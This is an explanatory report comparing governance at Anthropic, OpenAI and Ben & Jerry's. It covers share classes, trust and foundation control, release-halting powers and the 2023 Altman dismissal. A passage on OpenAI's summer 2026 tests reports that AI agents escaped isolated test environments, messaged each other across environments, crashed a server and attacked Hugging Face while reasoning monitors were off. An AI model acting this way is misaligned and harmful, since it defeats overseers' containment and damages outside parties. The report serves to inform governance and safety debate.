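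Most shareholder decisions need only a simple majority of the votes, so the founders can pass these resolutions even if every other shareholder opposes them. The prospectus warns Class A buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Investors bought the shares anyway, as they often do. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited by Lichtenberg. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points. Founders with promising companies can probably insist on keeping control, which may explain much of that gap.

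### When the founders disagree or leave

The founders vote the Class F share as a group. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the members of the company that holds it: Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei. If those who remain in the group cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally divide in proportion to the Class A votes.

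Suppose 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal. If four of the seven founders also favour it, all the Class F votes go to the proposal, and it gets 80% of the total. If the founders split three to three and the seventh abstains, the Class F votes divide 60 to 40, as the Class A votes did, so the proposal gets 60% and the Class A holders have decided the matter. Three dissenting founders therefore cannot cast the Class F votes against the proposal, but they can prevent the other founders from casting them all for it by persuading a fourth to abstain.

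The number of founders needed for a majority falls as founders leave, from four out of seven to three out of five to two out of three. The Class F share ends only when the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so two people could eventually control Anthropic's general vote.

A founder who leaves Anthropic, even for a competitor, may be able to stay in the group and keep voting on the company's affairs, unless the founders' own agreement requires them to stay in their jobs. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that the arrangement, modelled on one at the software company Palantir, would last as long as three founders each kept a minimum number of shares. Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say. If the minimum is the remaining 2%, that is about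 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the offer price of $83.

Once the Class F share ends, the Class A holders have the whole general vote. KSL reported that the board then divides into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. This is a staggered board, an old defence against takeovers that most large American companies have given up this century.

With seven directors, the groups might have two, two and three members, and shareholders would vote on one group a year. While the Trust still elects four directors, a bidder who bought every Class A share could win at most three seats. If the Class T share had ended, the bidder would need to win elections at two annual meetings to get four seats. The delay would give the company time to find another buyer, but it would equally slow shareholders who wanted to replace a reckless board.

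### Changing the Trust before the flotation

The Trust's power depends on both the charter, which gives the Class T share its right to elect directors, and the trust agreement, which determines who votes that share and for what purpose. An opponent who cannot delete the share might therefore change the trust that holds it. The drafters of Rolls-Royce's articles saw a similar danger and required notice of any change to the definitions behind the minister's veto.

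Anthropic said in its 2023 announcement that it expected the trustees to make most changes to the Trust by agreement with the board or the stockholders. Because the structure was experimental, it also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The announcement gave no percentages, but the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained more seats on the board, since the company would have more experience and more at stake.

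An early version of the charter added a second obstacle. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an amendment that modified the Trust needed a stockholder vote that reached a "Transfer Approval Threshold" and the support of at least 75% of the board, or four directors on a five-member board. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, an amendment would have needed support from at least two of those three. In 2023, when the Trust had not elected anyone, the rule protected it only if enough other directors opposed the amendment.

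As loops read it, the charter by October 2026 gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes, so the share itself was very secure. But loops presumed that the trust agreement, still unpublished at the time, let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. If so, the charter protected the Trust only to the extent that such a majority was hard to assemble.

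The main worry about the 2023 procedure was that investors might use it. An activist fund could buy shares until it and its allies reached the threshold, remove the Trust, install managers who cared more about profit and sell its shares at a higher price. Large investors such as Amazon and Google could make this easier if their shares counted towards the supermajority.

### The terms of 2026

After reading the October prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the power to overrule the Trust has moved from investors towards people inside the company.

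The exact override rule is unconfirmed, including which classes must vote, whether they vote together or separately, what majority each needs, and whether the override can abolish the Trust or only change it. The prospectus's cover page does not list the "limited matters" on which Class E shares vote. Popular AI describes them as "specified protections", and Business Standard's report, written a month before the filing, describes the employees' shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. A vote on the Trust's future would fit either description, but so would votes on other matters.

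Delaware's ordinary rules for charter amendments give the Trust two defences. Its four directors could refuse to propose the amendment, and the trustees, as the only Class T holder, could defeat it in a separate class vote. Mowshowitz's conclusion therefore holds only if there is a way round both. The trust agreement could let the founders and employees change the Trust directly, or the charter could make the Class T share convert or expire after a specified vote. KSL reported that Anthropic had planned for the possibility that the Class T stock "goes away", to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to Lichtenberg, the share has no expiry date, so some event would have to end it.

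Who could override the Trust depends on how the votes combine. If the override needs two-thirds of the general vote, with the Class F share included, no group of investors could succeed without the founders' company, because everyone else has only 49.9%. The company would need another 16.6 points, or about a third of the Class A votes, some of which the founders already own. If Class F and Class E must instead approve separately, the founders could still block an override, but outside investors would have no role. Only this second rule would let the employees protect the Trust from the founders.

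The table shows who decides the main questions. The first four rows are based on the disclosed voting rights and Delaware's ordinary rules, and the last on Mowshowitz's reading.

| Decision | The Trust | The founders, through Class F | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election of four directors | Elects and removes them, subject to an extra approval for one seat | No vote | Whoever gives the extra approval, which is unconfirmed |
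| Election of the other three directors | No vote | Decide if a majority of them agree | Class A holders decide if the founders cannot agree |
| A merger | Its directors can stop the board from approving it, but the Trust has no general vote | Can carry or defeat it in the general vote | Class A holders share the remaining 49.9% |
| A charter change that leaves Class T alone | Its directors can refuse to propose it | Can carry or defeat it in the general vote | A class whose special rights would suffer votes separately |
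| The end of the Trust | Unconfirmed whether it must consent | Can end it with the employees, according to Mowshowitz | Employees, through Class E, by an unconfirmed majority |

The extra approval in the first row could matter as much as the override. Zinner's diagram of the final prospectus shows the Trust electing four directors "with an additional approval requirement for one seat". If that approval must come from the founders, or from directors they elected, the Trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors. The founders or their directors could refuse every candidate for the fourth seat, which would leave it empty and produce the three-to-three board of summer 2026 without overruling the Trust. The risk is much smaller if the approval must come from someone independent of management.

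Anthropic has also provided for the Class T share passing to a holder who is not bound by the company's mission. KSL reported that directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. This protection is weak because a hostile holder would choose most of the directors, and the MPower case showed that directors of a public benefit corporation can satisfy their balancing duty fairly easily.

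### Protecting the mission or escaping the Trust

Anthropic justifies the Class F share by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Public shareholders tend to want revenue sooner, but they now cannot force the founders out of the three seats filled by the general vote or pass a resolution demanding faster releases.

The founders also have less to gain from such releases than most people with similar power. Together they own about 9% of the company, so a safety measure that reduced its value by $1 billion would cost them about $90 million. Once they have given away 80% of their stock, the same measure would cost them less than $20 million, about as much as a trust with a 2% stake like Patagonia's would lose. But the charities that receive the shares would lose the rest, which may still matter to a founder who cares about their work.

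Investors could not have taken over the board even without the founders' Class F share, because the Trust already elected four of seven directors. A merger also needs the board's approval before shareholders vote on it. The founders' share adds protection mainly by stopping hostile investors from filling the other three seats and then exploiting a vacancy among the Trust's four, and perhaps by stopping them from assembling a supermajority against the Trust. A smaller power would have secured these benefits. For example, Anthropic could have given the founders a veto over changes to the Trust without letting them elect directors or carry resolutions by themselves.

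The opposite reading is that the founders have become the one group the Trust cannot restrain. Popular AI points out that the arrangement concentrates authority in a few people whose judgments about safety and acceptable uses could shape Claude for years. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic "indefinitely", with the Trust taking over once enough of them leave. The Class F share does not give them that much control by itself, because it does not choose the board's majority. His claim is more convincing when the founders' management jobs and possible power over the Trust are included.

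To see how these powers would interact in a dispute over the chief executive, suppose the Trust's four directors decide that Dario Amodei is about to release a dangerous model.

1. They vote to dismiss him as chief executive and postpone the release. The founders cannot reverse this through a shareholder vote, because the decision belongs to the board.
2. Amodei loses his job but apparently not his place in the founders' company. If at least three other founders support him, the Class F share can keep him on the board as one of the three directors that shareholders elect.
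3. The founders try to overrule the Trust. If Mowshowitz is right, they need the employees' support.

The Trust can act before it can be overruled, which is valuable if the danger is immediate. An override would take time to organise, and the company could test the model in the meantime. The trustees are weaker in a longer dispute, because they know the founders may respond by changing the Trust. They might avoid a dispute they expect to lose, and outsiders would see only a Trust that never disagreed with management.

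The most important open question about the 2026 structure is therefore how much the employees' vote restrains the founders. Employees include the people who know Anthropic's unreleased models best, and many joined because of its stated mission. They could refuse to abolish a Trust that had raised a serious objection. But the founders lead the company that employs them, and its managers decide whom to hire and therefore who can receive Class E shares. Although those shares have no economic value, employees who also own ordinary stock would lose money if a delay lowered its price. A secret ballot and a high threshold would make it harder for the founders to take the employees' consent for granted.

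## The OpenAI Foundation's control over OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI and received 26% of the company's equity. One of its committees can also stop the release of a model without first replacing any directors. Anthropic's Trust, by contrast, elects four of the company's seven directors and has no financial stake.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, resisted a later plan to end the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI agreed to a different structure. On 28 October 2025, the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

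OpenAI accepted twenty conditions in return for the officials' assent. The California Attorney General (2025) set them out in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises a similar set.

### Class N stock, the stake and the warrant

The Foundation's power over the board comes from its Class N stock, which is separate from its 26% stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion at the time. The Foundation could therefore sell every ordinary share it owns and still choose the directors, which would leave it in much the same position as Anthropic's Trust. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

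The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. The warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which takes growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price ends above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. If a cautious policy left the price at nine times its starting level instead of eleven, the Foundation's ordinary shares would be worth 18% less and its warrant would be worth nothing.

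Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and former OpenAI staff who opposed the restructuring, worried that the warrant would encourage the Foundation to favour speed over caution. The warrant probably gives the Foundation little reason to rush any one release, because a few months' delay in 2026 should have little effect on the share price in 2040. A permanent limit on what OpenAI sells would cost the Foundation much more.

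While the Foundation holds the Class N stock, OpenAI needs its written approval to:

- amend the company's governance guidelines
- amend the article of the charter that states the mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create or issue other stock that votes in elections of directors, except that it can authorise more Class B common stock and use it to pay for acquisitions
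- change the charter or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder disproportionately

These vetoes would cover much of what MPower's lenders did. But the list does not mention borrowing, so a lender could still demand a contractual say over OpenAI's budget or managers. The list also does not generally protect the Foundation's 26% stake from dilution.

### How the Class N rights could end or weaken

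The Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock. It must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors. The memorandum does not list simply giving up the stock, but this would probably count as a change of control. A notice that omits required information does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21 days. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives the state time to go to court but does not let it veto the change.

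Shareholders can weaken the Foundation's control without its consent. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the Foundation alone can appoint directors but shares the power to remove them. Under the charter, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its fraction f against a removal, the fraction of the other shares needed to pass it is:

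(2/3) / (1 − f)

With the Foundation holding 26%, removing a director without its support would take the votes of 90% of the other shares, so Microsoft could have blocked a removal by siding with the Foundation. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, the figure would fall to 78%. The Foundation would still appoint the replacements, so investors could remove a director but not install their own. A director who wanted to keep the job might still become more careful about upsetting investors.

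Vacancies on OpenAI's board threaten the Foundation's control less than they threaten the Trust's at Anthropic, where one empty seat ended the Trust's majority. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, so those who remain after a vacancy are still its appointees.

### The mission-only rule

On safety and security questions, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, whereas PBC directors normally also weigh shareholders' financial interests. This rule is in the same article as the mission, so amending it requires the Foundation's approval.

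Suppose OpenAI could earn an extra $2 billion by launching a model now instead of spending three months repairing a serious weakness. The directors of an ordinary PBC could count the $2 billion in favour of launching, but OpenAI's directors cannot. They could still argue that the money would pay for safety research, or that waiting would give the lead to a less careful competitor, since both are claims about the mission. The rule bars one kind of reason but leaves every decision open, and directors who want to launch will often find a permitted reason.

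The rule's scope is also unclear. It applies to everything the Safety and Security Committee does in its official role, but OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security". Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and the mission conflict, such as lobbying. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in November 2025, host Rob Wiblin saw the vagueness as a strength. He said that if the committee can decide for itself what counts as safety, there is almost no limit to the constraints it could put on releases.

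### The committee's power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee started in May 2024 with much less power. Its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member (OpenAI, 2024). By November 2025 Altman was no longer on it. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone.

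Under the 2025 conditions, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also calls for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

An approval right is stronger than a right to object, because OpenAI cannot release a model until the committee approves it. If the committee can only object, OpenAI can release a model when the committee is slow or poorly informed, much as Rolls-Royce can change its definitions if the minister does not reply in time. OpenAI has not published the contract that would show which right the committee has.

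Astra, a model OpenAI released in early September 2026, is a useful example of how the process works.

1. Internal advisers assess the danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging whether a model is safe, gives this job to a Safety Advisory Group. In August OpenAI made a preliminary finding that Astra might have "critical" abilities in cyberattack, and it paused some training and testing. The framework did not yet specify any safeguards for a critical model, so the company had to work them out at the time. They included isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
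2. The chief executive decides. Stokel-Walker reports that the advisers make a recommendation but that Altman, or someone he designates, judges whether the model is safe enough to release. The mission-only rule may not bind this decision directly, because the memorandum applies it to the board and the committee and does not mention officers.
3. The committee can ask for more evidence, require more safeguards or refuse. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, wrote that it has the final say on releases, including Astra's.
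4. If managers released a model despite a refusal, the Foundation could replace the directors who let them, and the new board could dismiss the chief executive.

The committee either approved Astra or chose not to stop it. Neither the committee nor the company has said publicly what the committee asked for, or whether it was satisfied with the new safeguards.

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for information before a final review had delayed a model many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging but noted that outsiders don't know when or why the committee intervened. The formal requests may date from before the restructuring, since the committee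 already existed then. No permanent halt is publicly known.

When managers agree without resistance, they may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays they could easily accept. Outsiders would learn more from how managers responded to a request to abandon a finished model worth billions.

### What the committee must know to act in time

As chair, Kolter can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the directors regularly get, plus anything else they are given on safety. This keeps him from first learning of a decision in the news, but only if managers have told the board about it. The Foundation can also ask for access to OpenAI's research, models and employees, though the committee has to know what to ask for. If the company disagrees about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

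In summer 2026, OpenAI's own staff did not understand the danger in time. During tests of OpenAI models, AI agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain assembled the sequence from disclosures by OpenAI and others:

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | A team at OpenAI noticed that agents from separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not grasp what this meant |
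| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then patched |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |

About 700 agents carried out more than 17,000 actions in a weekend. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack. The automated monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

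To ask OpenAI not to resume, the committee would have needed a warning by 7 July. It is unknown whether anyone told it about the earlier escapes. A rule requiring staff to report every escape from a test environment straight to the committee would have given it at least ten days after 27 June to consider the escape, without relying on managers to recognise how serious it was.

The incident also raised a question about the committee's powers, because the agents did their damage during testing, before any release. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", so it should be able to require safer tests. Whether it can order OpenAI to stop training a model or using one internally probably depends on the unpublished contract.

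### The same people on both boards

When the new structure began, all eight of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said the overlap would "avoid fragmented governance". Its advantage is that the Foundation's directors learn about the company's plans while they can still change them, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to rely on notices and requests for information.

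The disadvantage is that the people with the power to dismiss the company's directors are mostly those directors themselves. In Denmark, the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out seven directors it had lost confidence in. To do the same, the OpenAI Foundation's board would have to vote to remove mostly its own members. Not For Private Gain argued that the power to appoint and remove directors is "effectively meaningless" if the people on both boards are loyal mainly to the company.

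Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* added that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that she thought the settlement offered better protection than earlier proposals, but said of people who serve on both boards that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The mission-only rule reduces this conflict on paper for safety decisions, because a director must put the mission first on either board. It helps less with commercial decisions that limit the committee's choices later, such as large contracts for computing power.

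OpenAI promised that within a year it would have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 it appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Their companies are significant OpenAI customers. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. He is a Foundation director, a member of the committee and a non-voting observer of the company's board.

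Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition, which requires two directors who are not on the company's board. California's condition calls for "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, to serve only on the Foundation's board, in addition to Kolter. OpenAI had written that a second Foundation director would "transition" to that role. Read literally, both describe an existing director leaving the company's board, but Christiano was a new director. Neither state is known to have objected. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now serve on both boards, as do three of the committee's five members.

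Christiano nevertheless changes the committee more than one would expect from the numbers. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, and he can judge technical evidence for himself. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He kept a post advising the US government on AI, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

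By November, Christiano's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover in the following year was about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He said of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". That research happens long before a release, so it is uncertain whether the committee could order OpenAI to stop it. If the committee decides by majority, Christiano would also need two of the other four members to agree.

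### The September 2026 assessment

Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record against the twenty commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, including the Foundation's control of the Class N stock and the committee's halt power, and presumed compliance on eight more. It considered OpenAI only partly compliant on protecting teenagers and other users, and potentially noncompliant on three commitments:

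- the mission-only rule, because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents
- the promise to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs
- the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent, because many of them have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the industry

For the other three, it was too early or there was too little information to tell. The campaign opposed the restructuring, so it has a reason to look for failures, but it credited OpenAI where it found evidence of compliance. Its case on the mission-only rule is the weakest of the three, because a company can make a bad safety decision without thinking about money, and no public document shows why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue.

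The complaint about staff is better supported. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that they had full-time staff to oversee the company. By then the Foundation had hired people to run its grants but had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The committee could hardly check the company's safety work independently if it had to use the company's staff.

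OpenAI has not publicly answered the assessment point by point. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the company's structure as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee its investigation, promised to update the Preparedness Framework and slowed some training. Taylor welcomed Christiano's appointment as a way to strengthen the committee's work. These steps address some of the criticism about expertise but not the request for dedicated staff.

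Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, rejected the arrangement when it was announced. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony that the committee had delayed models weakens that claim. But delaying a release is a much smaller imposition than replacing a board, which the Foundation has not tried to do under the new structure.

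### What a flotation would change

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for an IPO. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the company as saying "it may be a while". An IPO would not by itself end the Class N rights, and any charter amendment that singled them out would need the Foundation's approval. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the committee's contract would survive an IPO.

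Issuing new shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage stake, and this has probably begun. The campaign valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September, about 23% of the $852 billion valuation O'Brien reported. A smaller stake would make it easier for other shareholders to reach the two-thirds needed to remove a director, though there would also be many more shareholders to persuade.

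A stock-market listing would also make the financial cost of caution immediately visible. If halting a release made OpenAI's shares fall by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper, ten times what it said in March it planned to spend over the following year. The directors could not lawfully consider the shareholders' losses when deciding whether to halt the release, but they would see those losses the same day.

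Under the 2025 conditions, a publicly traded OpenAI would face stricter rules on board committees than Anthropic. Its memorandum with California requires the audit, compensation and nominating committees to consist only of independent directors, so Altman could not join them even if OpenAI qualified for the controlled-company exemption that let Anthropic put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

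If OpenAI had to file its contract with the Foundation alongside its prospectus, as Anthropic did with its trust agreement, the public could also check whether a release needs the committee's approval and whether the committee can stop a model before it is finished.

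## Two conflicts over control without ownership, at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's

The OpenAI Foundation can now replace the company's directors but has not done so. Before the restructuring, its board used a similar power when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Four days later it agreed to take him back. At the American ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, an independent board that owns no shares has fought the company's owners since 2021 over what the board may decide and, more recently, who may sit on it.

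### OpenAI, 17 to 21 November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit then had six directors, who chose their own successors. They controlled the for-profit subsidiary and, as Raconteur explains, owed their duty to "humanity, not OpenAI investors". Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary but had no seat on the board, and neither investors nor staff could vote a director out. Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, decided to dismiss Altman. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president.

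On Friday 17 November, Altman learned of his dismissal in a call that Sutskever had scheduled the evening before. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the directors briefed Microsoft shortly afterwards but told no other investors. OpenAI's managers learned of it from the public announcement. Brockman, whom the board had removed as a director, resigned that day, as did three senior researchers and dozens of other staff.

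On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the cause of Altman's dismissal was a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board" and not malfeasance, according to RTÉ. He thereby ruled out the explanations that might have persuaded employees to accept the decision. Investors including Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Sequoia Capital pressed for Altman's return. Khosla Ventures, an early backer, said it wanted him back but would support whatever he did next, in effect offering to fund a competitor.

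Altman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, making him OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

Early on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft "together with colleagues", as Good Morning America (2023) reported. The same day, almost all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees, an estimated 97% according to Michigan Public (2023), signed a letter saying they would leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

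Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two newcomers, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*, reported the formal completion of the deal on 29 November. Microsoft also got a non-voting observer seat on the board.

### Why the directors gave way

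The directors reversed the dismissal because they were about to control a company with almost no employees. If 97% of the 800 had left, about two dozen would have remained. No court ordered the reversal, and shareholders could not have forced it by vote.

Threats of mass resignation are usually weak, because most people need another job first and a research team needs computing power. Microsoft's offer removed both obstacles. The letter said Microsoft had assured all the signatories of jobs, and Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the employees could have moved together and continued much of the same work under the same boss.

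The employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Someone who planned to sell $1 million worth would probably get the cash if Altman came back, and might get very little if the staff left. The letter does not show how many people signed out of loyalty to Altman, how many wanted to save the share sale, and how many expected everyone else to leave.

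Even then, the directors could bargain, because only they could appoint their successors and Altman needed their agreement to return. They kept D'Angelo on the board, kept Altman and Brockman off it for the time being, and obtained an independent investigation. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, after the investigation ended.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out that investigation for the new board and found that a breakdown in trust had prompted the dismissal, rather than concerns about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker recalls. It also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion and had not expected to destabilise the company, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

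In later accounts, the line between trust and safety looks less clear. According to reporting by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety approvals are less able to oversee safety, even if they have no complaint about a particular model.

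In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer friendly to Altman. He had written the other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and Murati had supplied much of the evidence. He also testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic during the crisis.

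The directors had therefore prepared a long case against Altman for their own use, but almost no explanation for the staff who would work under the new chief executive. They kept the plan secret because Altman could have organised resistance if warned. As a result, they had only one vague sentence to offer when staff asked for reasons on Friday night. Murati, who had supplied evidence against Altman, still joined the demand for his return.

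### The bargain at Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, the consumer-goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total, according to Unilever (2000). The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had built the brand on political activism as well as ice cream. They wanted the activism to continue under an owner that might come to dislike it. Cohen (2022), in *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*, later filed the merger agreement in court. Section 6.14 divides control between a board and Unilever, which acts through an American subsidiary:

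- The board has eleven seats. Seven go to independent directors, two to people chosen by a company called Meadowbrook Lane, one to Unilever's choice and one to the chief executive.
- The independent directors serve one-year terms and nominate their own successors, whom Unilever must elect. Unilever can remove one of them only if a majority of them ask for it in writing.
- The board has "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the brand. A majority can stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if it reasonably finds that this would damage the brand's essential integrity.
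- Unilever has primary responsibility for finances, operations and everything else. It settles the annual business plan if the two sides cannot agree, and it appoints and dismisses the chief executive after consulting a committee of directors in good faith.

The seven independent directors could veto products and marketing without anyone else's support. But the veto restrained a chief executive whose pay and job depended on Unilever. The agreement also left the scope of the social mission open to dispute. A statement about a war might further that mission but could also affect Unilever's sales in dozens of countries.

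The agreement let two named directors, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, sue Unilever at Unilever's expense, but only over promises such as employee benefits, a living wage and keeping operations in Vermont. Directors could also sue over improper removals and appointments. For the powers over mission and brand, the agreement named no enforcer except the parties to it, Unilever's subsidiary and a company that Unilever now owned. Press reports at the time overstated how easily the board could defend itself. Food Online (2000) wrote that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement.

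For two decades the arrangement apparently worked well enough. The independent directors say they prevented the closure of a Vermont factory, resisted cheaper ingredients and kept out genetically modified ones. They make these claims in *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief they filed jointly with the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. The company also gave the charitable foundation more than $68 million over 24 years.

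### The West Bank decision

In July 2020 the board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and the company announced the decision a year later. Several American state pension funds then sold Unilever shares or cut back their dealings with it. Other shareholders sued, arguing that Unilever should have warned them when the board made its decision. According to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*, Judge Lorna Schofield ruled that Unilever had no duty to do so, because Unilever, not the board, had operational control over whether to carry out the boycott, and it never carried it out.

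In 2022 Unilever sold the brand and trademark rights for Israel to Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, which allowed him to keep selling in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever that July, arguing that the sale broke the merger agreement (Fortune, 2022). The agreement partly supported the directors because it gave them a say over uses of the trademark. But it described that power as a right to stop actions by the chief executive, and Unilever had made this sale itself. A judge declined to block the sale while the case continued.

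The two sides settled in December 2022, and Zinger kept the business. According to the directors' brief, Unilever agreed to respect the board's primary responsibility for the mission and brand, and to seek its approval for decisions affecting them. It also promised $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and $20 million over at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which buys from Palestinian farmers.

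The Ben & Jerry's directors lost the decision they had gone to court over but obtained $25 million in promised payments, about 8% of what Unilever had paid for the company. They had to sue again for some of the money. In a similar exchange, BP gave the British government undertakings over Britoil, but the government kept its special share until it was satisfied that BP had fulfilled them.

### Statements about Gaza and the chief executive

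The next dispute was over what the brand could say. In December 2023 the board and Ben & Jerry's managers proposed a statement calling for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza. The directors allege that Unilever threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if they went ahead, and that it blocked the statement and then three more within six months. They also say that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice-cream business, stopped a post for inauguration day in January 2025 because it mentioned Donald Trump.

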